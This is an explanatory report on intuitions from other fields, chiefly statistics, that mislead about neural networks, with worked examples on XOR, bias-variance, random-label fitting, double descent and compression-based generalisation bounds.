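# Intuitions from other fields that mislead about neural networks

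## What a neural network is and what it means to import an intuition

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Neural networks label photographs, transcribe speech and translate languages, and they include the large language models behind chatbots. Most people who study, build or regulate them first trained in another field, such as statistics, optimisation (the mathematics of finding the best setting for many quantities at once), engineering, neuroscience, software security, psychology or linguistics. Each field supplies expectations about how a complicated system should behave. Some of these expectations have held up well for neural networks, and others have failed when tested.

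The name "neural network" is itself borrowed from biology. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace it to a simplified model of the brain cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, and add that modern networks for language no longer draw on that biology. A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations, which anyone can do by hand if the network is small enough.

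### A network with nine parameters

The "exclusive or" (XOR) task has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The right answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Schmidt-Thieme's university lecture *Deep Learning* sets this up as a learning problem with four examples, one for each possible pair of inputs.

A network for the task needs only three units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The rule here keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. This network has a layer of two units, whose activations are h₁ and h₂, followed by a single output unit, which outputs its sum without applying the rule. The layer between input and output is called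 a hidden layer, and "deep" learning means learning with many layers.

The weights and biases together are the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, which makes nine. Suppose that they start out like this:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

| Inputs | Right answer | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output after one training step |
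|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

Three outputs are right and the last is wrong by 1. The loss combines these errors into a single score. Schmidt-Thieme uses the average of the squared errors, which here is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, then moves the parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the fourth example has an error, so it alone determines the first step. The loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of increase in that example's output. The weight on h₂ is multiplied by an activation of 1, so its slope is 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves it from −1 to −1.05. The weight on h₁ is multiplied by an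 activation of 2, so its slope is 1, and the same step size moves it from 1 to 0.9. The other seven parameters each move by 0.05.

The loss falls to about 0.10, and a second step brings it to about 0.09. Gradient descent lowers the average loss, so individual examples can get worse along the way. The last column of the table shows that the first step lowered the wrong output from 1 to 0.41 but also changed the three outputs that had been exactly right. Two of them fell from 1 to 0.66, and the other fell from 0 to −0.05.

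Someone who already understands the problem could skip all this and change only the weight on h₂, from −1 to −2, which gives the right answer on all four rows. A person can find this shortcut only because the task is so small that they can see what each number does.

The network could not compute XOR without its activation function. If units only multiplied and added, any stack of layers would reduce to one formula of the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c. For any such formula, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR requires these totals to be 0 and 2, so no choice of weights would work. *The many faces of deep learning* (Vicente, 2019) describes a non-linear layer as folding the cloud of data points until a simple rule can separate them. The hidden layer above does this by giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of activations.

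XOR is unusual in that its four training examples are all the possible inputs. A network that labels photographs will be given pictures that were not in its training data, and its users care about how it labels those. Developers therefore hold back some examples as test data. According to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, developers usually accept the trained network if it does well on the test data, and otherwise change settings such as the number of layers or the step size and train again.

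### From numbers to text

A language model is a network of this kind that takes text as input, split into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English words are often one token each, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. It then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities that each token comes next.

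Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that follows in the training text. It is 0.82 if that token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The average loss over a long stretch of text plays the same role as the squared error did for XOR, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters in the same way. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer.

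To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt (the text a user types in) can lead to different replies.

Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete language model, including its training code, in a single file of 200 lines. Kartones, in *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, shows a run of it on 32,033 names, with a vocabulary of 27 tokens and 4,192 parameters. After 1,000 steps the loss was about 2.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 7% on the correct token. Guessing uniformly among the 27 tokens would give a loss of 3.30, or a probability of about 4%. Commercial models are far larger. Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and they put the largest current models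 at many trillions of parameters.

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training from the same parameters on smaller, chosen sets of data. Jurafsky and Martin list three such stages after pretraining. The first uses instructions with suitable responses. The second uses pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have preferred one. The third uses problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics, and rewards reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Pretraining and fine-tuning both change the network's parameters, whereas a prompt changes only the activations while the network runs.

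Researchers can learn what a part of a trained network contributes by removing or silencing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. In the corrected XOR network, with a weight of −2 on h₂, fixing h₂ at zero leaves the first three answers right and changes the last from 0 to 2. Fixing h₁ at zero makes every answer wrong except the first.

Researchers can also do the reverse and remove everything except the part in question. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports both tests on small language models in which the researchers had forced most weights to zero. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a small group of connections that still did the task when the rest of the model was deleted, and the model failed when they deleted those few connections.

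### A function that nobody wrote

People write a neural network's training procedure and choose its data, but nobody writes the resulting function. Karpathy wrote 200 lines of code, but he did not write the 4,192 numbers that Kartones's run produced. If the training file had held the names of rivers instead, the same code would have produced different numbers. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) draws the same contrast for image recognition, where fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that consists of millions of weights after training.

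People use neural networks because training can find rules that no one knows how to write by hand, such as the rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* counts it as an advantage that the designer only has to find the right family of functions and can leave training to choose the function within it.

A trained network has no design to consult for an explanation of what it does. When an ordinary program does something puzzling, an engineer can look for the line responsible and perhaps ask whoever wrote it. A network's parameters can all be inspected, but they come with no explanation of their values. Stein and Raidl argue that even the designers, who can record every step of training, may not understand how it produced the result. The outcome depends on the initial weights and the particular data, and each adjustment affects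 later ones. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, because removing its causes would mean changing how networks learn.

Theory also gives little help in predicting how a network will behave. Vicente wrote in 2019 that there were hardly any mathematical guarantees about how well networks learn real tasks, partly because no one can say precisely what real data, such as the set of all natural photographs, look like. Someone who wants a prediction therefore often has to either run the experiment or reason from something that seems similar. Experiments on large networks are expensive, while reasoning from a familiar field is free and feels reliable because it worked in that field.

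### What makes an intuition imported

Vicente welcomes the mixture of fields. He compares their views of deep learning to several proofs of one theorem, each showing the same object from another side. But a proof lists its assumptions, so a reader can check whether they hold in a new setting, and an experienced person's intuition about what is bound to happen rarely comes with such a list.

An imported intuition is a conclusion that someone carries from its home field, where it was formed and usually holds, to another field without checking whether the conditions that made it true still apply. Skipping that check is a mistake even if the conclusion turns out to be true in the new field, whether because the same conditions hold there or because something else makes it true.

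For example, a cook from the coast knows that an egg is hard after ten minutes in boiling water. This rule depends on air pressure near that of sea level, where water boils at about 100 °C, but nobody on the coast has any reason to mention that. In La Paz, some 3,600 metres up, water boils at roughly 88 °C, so the same ten minutes leave the egg soft. Heat still sets an egg there, and more time still sets it further, so the cook only has to change the number of minutes.

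The same four questions apply to every case of an intuition carried over to neural networks:

1. What did people expect?
2. Which condition in the home field supported the expectation?
3. Which experiment tested it on neural networks?
4. What part of it survived?

The second question takes the most work because textbooks in the home field often leave the condition unstated. The fourth matters because a failed prediction seldom discredits all the knowledge behind it. Someone who rejects everything a field offers after one such failure may be making another mistake of the same kind.

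This report covers the best documented cases from the seven fields named at the start. In each, the expectation was sound in the field it came from, and experiments on actual networks give evidence about whether it holds for them. People write more about surprising failures than about expectations that came true, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often imported intuitions go wrong. The report also includes some successful imports for comparison.

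The evidence that anyone held a given expectation also varies. Some errors are documented, meaning that a named person or group stated the expectation in print. Others are reconstructed, meaning that a field's textbooks imply the expectation but nobody is on record as applying it to neural networks. A reconstructed error is weaker evidence of what people believed, even when an experiment clearly contradicts the expectation.

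Several of those misled were experts in their own field. Unlike a beginner, who has no firm expectation to carry over, an expert has seen the same conclusion confirmed for years, always under the same conditions, and it is easy to stop noticing conditions that never vary.

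## Statistics: the expectation that a network with too many parameters will overfit

Statistics students learn early to distrust a model that has many parameters, or adjustable numbers, and few data points to set them by. Such a model can fit the accidents of its training data so closely that its predictions on new data get worse. This is called overfitting. Many neural networks look like extreme cases because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. A statistician in the 1990s had good reason to expect them to fail outside the training data.

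The algebra behind this expectation is correct for any learning method, but the expectation also relied on an assumption about how models behave as they grow, and that assumption failed.

### Bias and variance

Suppose that a quantity y depends on an input x through an unknown rule f, plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Someone collects a training set, fits a model to it and obtains a prediction ŷ for a given x. Another training set of the same size would have led to a different ŷ, so let m be the average of ŷ over all the training sets that could have come up. The error on a new observation then splits into three pieces:

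y − ŷ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − ŷ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms vanish on average, because the new noise y − f has mean zero and is independent of the training set, f − m is a fixed number, and m − ŷ averages zero by the definition of m. This leaves the bias-variance decomposition:

average squared error = σ² + (f − m)² + average of (ŷ − m)²

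No model can have an expected squared error below the noise variance σ². The squared bias measures how far the average prediction is from the true value, and the variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. If the true value is 10 and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 11, 12 and 13, then the average prediction m is 12, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 2/3. These add up to 4⅔, which equals the average squared distance from 10, (1 + 4 + 9)/3.

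A model with few parameters tends to have high bias. For example, a straight line fitted to points on a curve will miss the bends, whichever points are in the sample. Extra parameters let the model follow the bends but also the noise, so its predictions vary more from sample to sample, which is called variance. If bias falls and variance rises as parameters are added, their sum forms a U-shaped curve, and the best model is at the bottom.

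In linear regression, this expectation becomes a rule to keep the number of parameters below the number of data points, and preferably well below. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of p features (measured properties of the input), and least squares chooses the p weights that best fit n data points. As p approaches n, the fit follows the noise more closely, and at p = n it passes through every point exactly.

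The bias-variance decomposition does not involve p, so the U shape and the counting rule depend on a further claim, that variance keeps rising as long as the model keeps growing. This is true of ordinary least squares up to p = n. Few statisticians had a reason to go past that point, because beyond it infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and least squares alone does not determine which to use.

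### The 1992 case against general-purpose networks

The best documented application of this reasoning to neural networks is Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They treated a network as one of many flexible methods that assume little about the form of the answer and let the data determine it. They measured bias and variance directly by training the same network on many training sets and comparing the results.

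In one experiment, networks learned from 100 examples to classify points as above or below a wavy line. The largest network, with 15 hidden units, did best when all the labels were correct, but a network with a single hidden unit did best when the labels near the line were partly random. The bias-variance trade-off predicts this pattern, since noisy labels make variance add more to the error.

Their other experiment used 1,200 digits handwritten by 12 people. Each digit was a 16-by-16 grid of black or white pixels, and they flipped each pixel with a probability of 0.2 to make the task harder. They trained networks on 200 digits at a time and tested them on 600 others. With four hidden units, the test error was lowest after about 100 training steps and then rose, although the fit to the training data kept improving. They therefore stopped training each size of network when its test error was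 lowest. Under this procedure, bias fell and variance rose as they added hidden units, except for a dip in variance among the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete training and early stopping. By their rough conversion, the lowest error they reached corresponds to getting about 40% of the digits wrong.

The largest network had 24 hidden units, or 6,418 parameters, and it learned from 200 images. Even if each image counts as ten numbers to fit, one for each possible digit, the network had about three times as many parameters as numbers to fit. That is far more than the counting rule allows, yet the variance had not risen sharply. But the experiments stopped training early, so the result is only weak evidence of what would have happened with a complete fit.

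From these experiments and from statistical theory, they concluded that a machine flexible enough to learn any task has low bias and so must have high variance, which only a very large training set can reduce. For a task such as reading any handwriting on any surface in any light, they thought a large enough training set existed only in theory. They also saw no reason to expect hidden units to do much better than other flexible methods. They judged the networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", and believed that designers would have to build in the important properties by hand.

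They also had some evidence for building in prior knowledge. A simple classifier that labels each digit by its most similar training examples improved markedly when they replaced pixel-by-pixel comparison with a similarity measure that ignores shifts and tolerates small distortions, and it then beat the neural network.

Networks now do the kinds of task that the 1992 article discussed, including recognising objects in ordinary photographs. In his essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls the article pessimistic and uses it to open his discussion of why deep learning differs from other predictive methods. If it does differ, the weak step in the 1992 argument is the premise that a network is just another flexible method, whose variance grows in the same way. Training sets also grew far beyond what Geman and colleagues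 thought practical. But more data cannot fully explain the networks' success, because the networks grew too, and many still had more parameters than training examples.

### Perfect fits to meaningless labels

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns that a model with no error on its training data is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin, Hsu and colleagues quote this passage in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and describe the view as still widely accepted at the time.

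Zhang, Bengio and colleagues challenged the expectation that a network with too many parameters will overfit with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. A photograph of a cat might now be labeled "truck", and no rule connected the pictures to their labels. They then trained several standard networks on this data, with the same settings as for the true labels.

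The table gives results without regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. In the fully connected networks, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly.

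| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

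The networks trained on random labels did no better on new pictures than guessing, which gets 10% right with ten classes. Yet they fitted nearly all of the 50,000 random labels, and training took only moderately longer than it did with the true labels.

The small Inception network has 33 parameters for every training image, enough to fit pure noise. It also reached zero training error on true labels. According to the textbook warning, it should then have predicted poorly, but it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. The parameters, the number of examples and the training procedure were the same for noise and for true labels, so the parameter count cannot be used to distinguish the network that generalises (predicts well on new data) from the one that does not.

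The same holds for some subtler measures, such as Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of models can fit random labels. Theorists use it to put an upper limit on the gap between training error and test error. For networks that fit random labels perfectly, Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When trained on the true labels, again without regularisation, it classified 59.80% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Using all the regularisation methods raised accuracy to 77.84%. The network still generalised to a large extent without them, although traditional theory had treated some form of regularisation as necessary for a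 model with more parameters than data points.

The table supports one part of the 1992 argument by Geman and colleagues, that designers need to build helpful biases into a network. The small Inception network and the fully connected network with three hidden layers have about the same number of parameters and were trained on the same images, yet their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points. Much of the difference presumably comes from the convolutional design, which builds in the assumption that a useful pattern can occur anywhere in an image. Geman and colleagues did not expect that a network with such a design could learn the rest through training.

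### Error that falls a second time

Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can avoid overfitting, but they tested only a few sizes. Belkin and colleagues studied how test error changes as a model grows past the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which it can fit its training data exactly.

Their cleanest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The model was a two-layer network with fixed random weights in its first layer. The researchers fitted only the output weights, so they could compute the best ones exactly, without the uncertainties of gradient descent. When many sets of weights fitted the data perfectly, they chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

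As the number of features grew, the test error first fell and then rose, following the familiar U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, one for each training image, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

They found a similar curve for an ordinary network with one hidden layer, training all its weights on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs for each image, there were 40,000 numbers to fit, and the threshold lay at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Networks below the threshold were hard to train reliably, so the researchers started each one from the trained weights of the next smaller one. With random starting weights throughout, the results varied more, but both descents were still visible. Random forests, which average the outputs of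 many decision trees and involve no neural network, behaved in much the same way.

Their explanation relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. At the threshold there is essentially only one way to fit the data, usually a contorted one. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and a procedure that favors small weights will find a smooth one. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting models exactly to ten data points. With 40 random features, the weights had a norm (a measure of their overall size) of about 695, after adjustment for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159, and the curve between the points was visibly smoother.

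### A worked example

Linear regression is simple enough to show where the peak and the second descent come from. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives exact formulas for this case. Trevor Hastie, the paper's first author, is also the first author of the textbook that warned against zero training error.

This example has n data points and p independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and g = p/n. The squares of the true weights add up to 1, which is the strength of the signal, and the noise has variance 0.25. When several sets of weights fit equally well, the model uses the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent on the squared error reaches without any added constraint if it starts from zero.

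For large n and p, the error above the noise floor is

0.25g / (1 − g) when g is below 1

(1 − 1/g) + 0.25 / (g − 1) when g is above 1

| g | Features, if there are 200 data points | Squared bias | Variance | Error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 220 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

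A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. Close to the threshold, regression does much worse than this, and at g = 1 the formulas give an infinite error. Anyone who increased the number of features from 100 to 180 would see the error grow ninefold and would reasonably conclude that adding features was a mistake.

Beyond the threshold the variance falls again symmetrically. It is 0.25 both with half as many features as data points and with twice as many. It falls because extra features let the model spread its weights. Suppose a single data point has y = 2 and every feature equal to 1. With one feature, the weight has to be 2, and its square is 4. With four features, the minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of 0.5, and the squares add up to 1. The model spreads noise in the training data across the weights in the same way. On a new data point, where the features take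 unrelated values, the many small errors this produces partly cancel, whereas a single large error would not.

In this example, overparameterisation increases bias, the opposite of what the U-shaped curve suggests. The 200 data points give the model information about only 200 directions in the space of possible weights, so it misses half of the signal on average with 400 features and nine-tenths with 2,000. This is why the error rises again from 0.75 at g = 2, its lowest point beyond the threshold, to 0.93 at g = 10.

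In this simple model, the second descent does not reach an error as low as the best one before the peak. Its lowest error is 0.75, and every model with g below 0.75 does better. A statistician would therefore be right to follow the counting rule here.

The second descent reaches a lower error than the first only if additional features bring in information that the model lacked. Hastie and colleagues worked out two such cases. In one, the true rule depends on more features than the model includes, so each new feature can recover some of the missing signal. Bias then falls for a while beyond the threshold, and if the model was missing enough signal to begin with, the lowest error occurs beyond the peak. The error still rises again if the model grows large enough.

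In the other case, all the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, like a hundred imprecise thermometers measuring the temperature of one room. Adding thermometers never makes the task harder, and it averages out their individual errors. For natural choices of the settings, the model's error then keeps falling as the model grows beyond the threshold, so the largest model is best. Real images plausibly resemble this case more than the first table, because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information about the same few objects.

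The survey *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* describes how a perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise at the training points and, in favourable conditions, hardly affects predictions elsewhere.

These formulas carry over to neural networks only in part. Hastie and colleagues point out that the correspondence is close when a network is so wide that training barely changes its weights. Ordinary networks learn their features during training, whereas in the regression the features are given. Direct measurements on networks suggest an even larger departure from the textbook picture. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that bias and variance can both fall as the number of parameters grows.

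### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in the kinds of network that practitioners were using. They trained versions of ResNet18, an image network, from very narrow up to its standard width, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image datasets with 10 and 100 classes. Each version went through the training data 4,000 times. They ran similar tests on a simpler five-layer convolutional network and on translation models built as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

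In some runs, between 5% and 20% of the training images had wrong labels. In these runs, as the network got wider, test error rose to a peak at about the width where the network could just fit its training data, and then fell. Without the label noise, test error still peaked on CIFAR-100 and the translation tasks, but on CIFAR-10 it only levelled off for a stretch. Double descent therefore depends partly on how hard the data are to fit, and it may not appear on a clean, easy dataset.

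The location of the peak depended on more than the number of parameters. It moved towards larger networks when the researchers added label noise, used more training examples or enlarged the dataset with shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They therefore replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. They hypothesised that making a model larger or training it longer improves it when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may make it worse when the two are close. They deliberately left the hypothesis informal, because they had no principled way to define "almost no error" (they used a limit of 0.1) and could not say how close the two numbers must be for the model to get worse.

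Since longer training lets a network fit more examples, the hypothesis predicts that a single network can pass through the peak while it trains. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network did fall, rise and fall again during training. In 1992, Geman and colleagues had seen the first fall and the rise in a network with four hidden units, and had reasonably decided to stop training there. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that stopping early was best for medium-sized networks, which can only just fit their data.

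Training a network on more data can make it perform worse, although statisticians and machine-learning engineers firmly agree that more data normally reduces error. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so adding data can leave a model of fixed size barely able to fit its training set, which is where test error tends to peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found that transformers of certain sizes translated German into English worse after training on 18,000 examples than after training on 4,000.

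Most of these effects disappear if training stops when test error is lowest, because the network then never fits its training data completely. The experiments showed one exception, on CIFAR-100, and no case in which extra data hurt when training was stopped this way.

### Why the second descent came as a surprise

Belkin and colleagues suggest that researchers had missed the peak because of their working habits. Classical statistics usually dealt with a small, fixed set of features, and when statisticians did use very flexible models, they almost always added regularisation, which flattens or removes the peak. People who trained neural networks commonly stopped early, which has the same effect. The peak is also narrow, so a researcher who tried only a few network sizes could easily miss it and conclude that bigger was always better.

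*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the pattern back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data. They varied the number of training examples, while Belkin and colleagues varied the size of the model, but the ratio of the two is what matters, and physicists who studied learning often plotted their results against it. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings, the error of minimum-norm regression falls as the ratio moves away from its value at the peak. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding features made of random numbers could improve a classifier at the peak. Two years later Duin published curves for real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

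Loog and colleagues add that some methods never show a peak. In the early experiments, the error of support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, fell steadily. They also grant that Belkin and colleagues went well beyond the earlier work by finding double descent in neural networks and random forests. Still, the central fact about minimum-norm regression appeared in *Europhysics Letters* three years before Geman and colleagues published their article.

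## Statistics: what parameter counting left out, and where its warnings still hold

If physicists had seen the second descent by 1989, perhaps statistics was never wrong about large networks and people had only read it too narrowly. Researchers disagree about this. Zhang and colleagues republished their random-label experiment in 2021 with "still" added to the title, and maintained that the success of deep networks requires rethinking generalisation. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that it never did, because the necessary theory had existed for decades and many simpler models behave the same way. He quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with "more parameters than the number of data points".

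Neither side defends the raw parameter count as a measure of how easily a model overfits. They disagree about whether statistics already had a better measure.

### Counting the parameters that a model uses

One repair keeps the U-shaped curve and changes the quantity on its horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reanalysed the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not involve neural networks. In one of these, Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single decision tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Both steps add parameters, but extra leaves eventually make a tree follow noise, while averaging extra trees smooths the noise out. The error peaks at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

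Linear regression has a similar switch, though it is harder to see. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the minimum-norm solution still fits only as many quantities as there are data points, and adding features improves what the model builds those quantities from.

Curth and colleagues compare all these models using an "effective" number of parameters. Each model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They square the weights, add them up, average the result over new inputs and multiply by the number of training examples, n. A method that averages the labels of the k most similar examples gives each label a weight of 1/k, so its effective number is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, the effective number is 10,000 for a method that copies the single nearest label and 100 for one that averages the nearest 100.

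In the earlier regression example, with 200 data points, the effective number of parameters can differ greatly from the raw count. It is 1,800 with 180 features and 2,000 with 220 features, but drops to 200 with 400 features and to about 22 with 2,000 features. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number in the experiments they had reanalysed, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

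This is partly true by construction, because the measure is built from variance and must fall when variance falls. The measure also depends on how the fitted model weights its data, so it cannot replace a quick parameter count made before fitting. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, but Wilson reports a related result for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. The number of directions in parameter space that the data determine rose up to the threshold and then fell.

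Curth and colleagues also give a reason classical statisticians would not have seen a second descent. These statisticians often studied predictions of new, noisy measurements at the same inputs used to fit the model. A model that fits its data perfectly can only repeat the old measurement at each input, so its expected squared error is twice the noise variance, however many parameters it has.

### A preference in place of a limit

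Wilson's explanation, like that of Belkin and colleagues, relies on inductive bias. A hard bias rules solutions out, as when a statistician allows only straight lines, while a soft bias allows every solution but penalizes some.

His main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. The loss includes a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the weight wⱼ on xʲ, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a weight on x¹⁰ adds 512 times as much to the loss as an equal weight on x. The model will therefore use high powers only when they are needed to fit the data.

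An example with two data points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), shows how much this matters. A polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ has 151 parameters, and infinitely many settings of them fit both points exactly. For each of three penalty rules, the table gives the exact fit with the lowest penalty. For comparison, a straight line through the points would predict 0.5 at x = 0.5.

| Penalty on the weight of xʲ | Weight on x | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
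|---|---|---|
| The same for every power | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Doubles with each power | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Grows tenfold with each power | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The first polynomial stays near zero most of the way and then rises sharply to reach the second point. The other two have just as many parameters but give sensible predictions. Extending all three to x¹⁰⁰⁰ would worsen the first one's prediction to 0.001 and leave the other two predictions unchanged to two decimal places.

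Wilson fitted polynomials to between 10 and 100 examples from three rules. At every sample size, a 15th-order polynomial with a growing penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. With a 150th-order polynomial, he reproduced benign overfitting, in which a model can fit pure noise perfectly yet still predict well when the data have structure. He also describes a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model without a neural network, that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly with some of the labels altered. Its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of altered labels grew.

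The helpful bias that Geman and colleagues called for therefore does not have to be a restriction. Convolutional networks have a built-in rule that treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in an image. Transformers lack this rule, yet Wilson cites measurements in which trained image transformers followed it more closely than convolutional networks did. A person chose the polynomial's penalty, but nobody writes down a network's bias toward certain solutions, so researchers have to find out what it is.

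### A guarantee without a parameter count

The older theory that Wilson has in mind includes a guarantee called the countable-hypothesis bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a single model is chosen before anyone looks at the data, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of independent examples.

Training chooses a model after looking at the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model that training might have chosen. Let δ be the total risk of failure that the user accepts. Before seeing the data, the user gives each model h a share P(h) of that risk, with shares that add up to no more than 1. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

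true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A natural choice is to halve a model's share for each bit needed to store it. A model that compresses to 10,000 bits then has a share of 2^−10,000, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 6,931. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. With one million examples, the gap between training error and true error is at most √(6,934 / 2,000,000), or 5.9 percentage points.

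The number of parameters does not appear in this calculation, so a network could have a million or a billion, as long as it compresses to 10,000 bits. Without compression, a million parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 16 million bits. The formula then limits the gap to 235 percentage points, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100.

The bound also distinguishes random labels from true ones, which the parameter count could not. In the random-label experiment, 50,000 labels drawn from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and almost no such set of labels has a shorter description. A network that has memorised them cannot be compressed below that size, so the limit on the gap between training and test error is at least 107 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that puts the CIFAR-10 error of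 a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from one model to a range of similar models that fit the data. Specifying a range takes fewer bits than specifying exact weights, so the bound can be tighter.

### What the bounds leave unexplained

Given these bounds, explaining why networks generalise means explaining why training finds networks that both fit the data and compress well. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, and he calls the reason an open question. One clue is that the training method seems to matter less than many people assumed. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalised about as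 well as ones trained in the usual way, which suggests that most of the parameter settings that fit the data also generalise.

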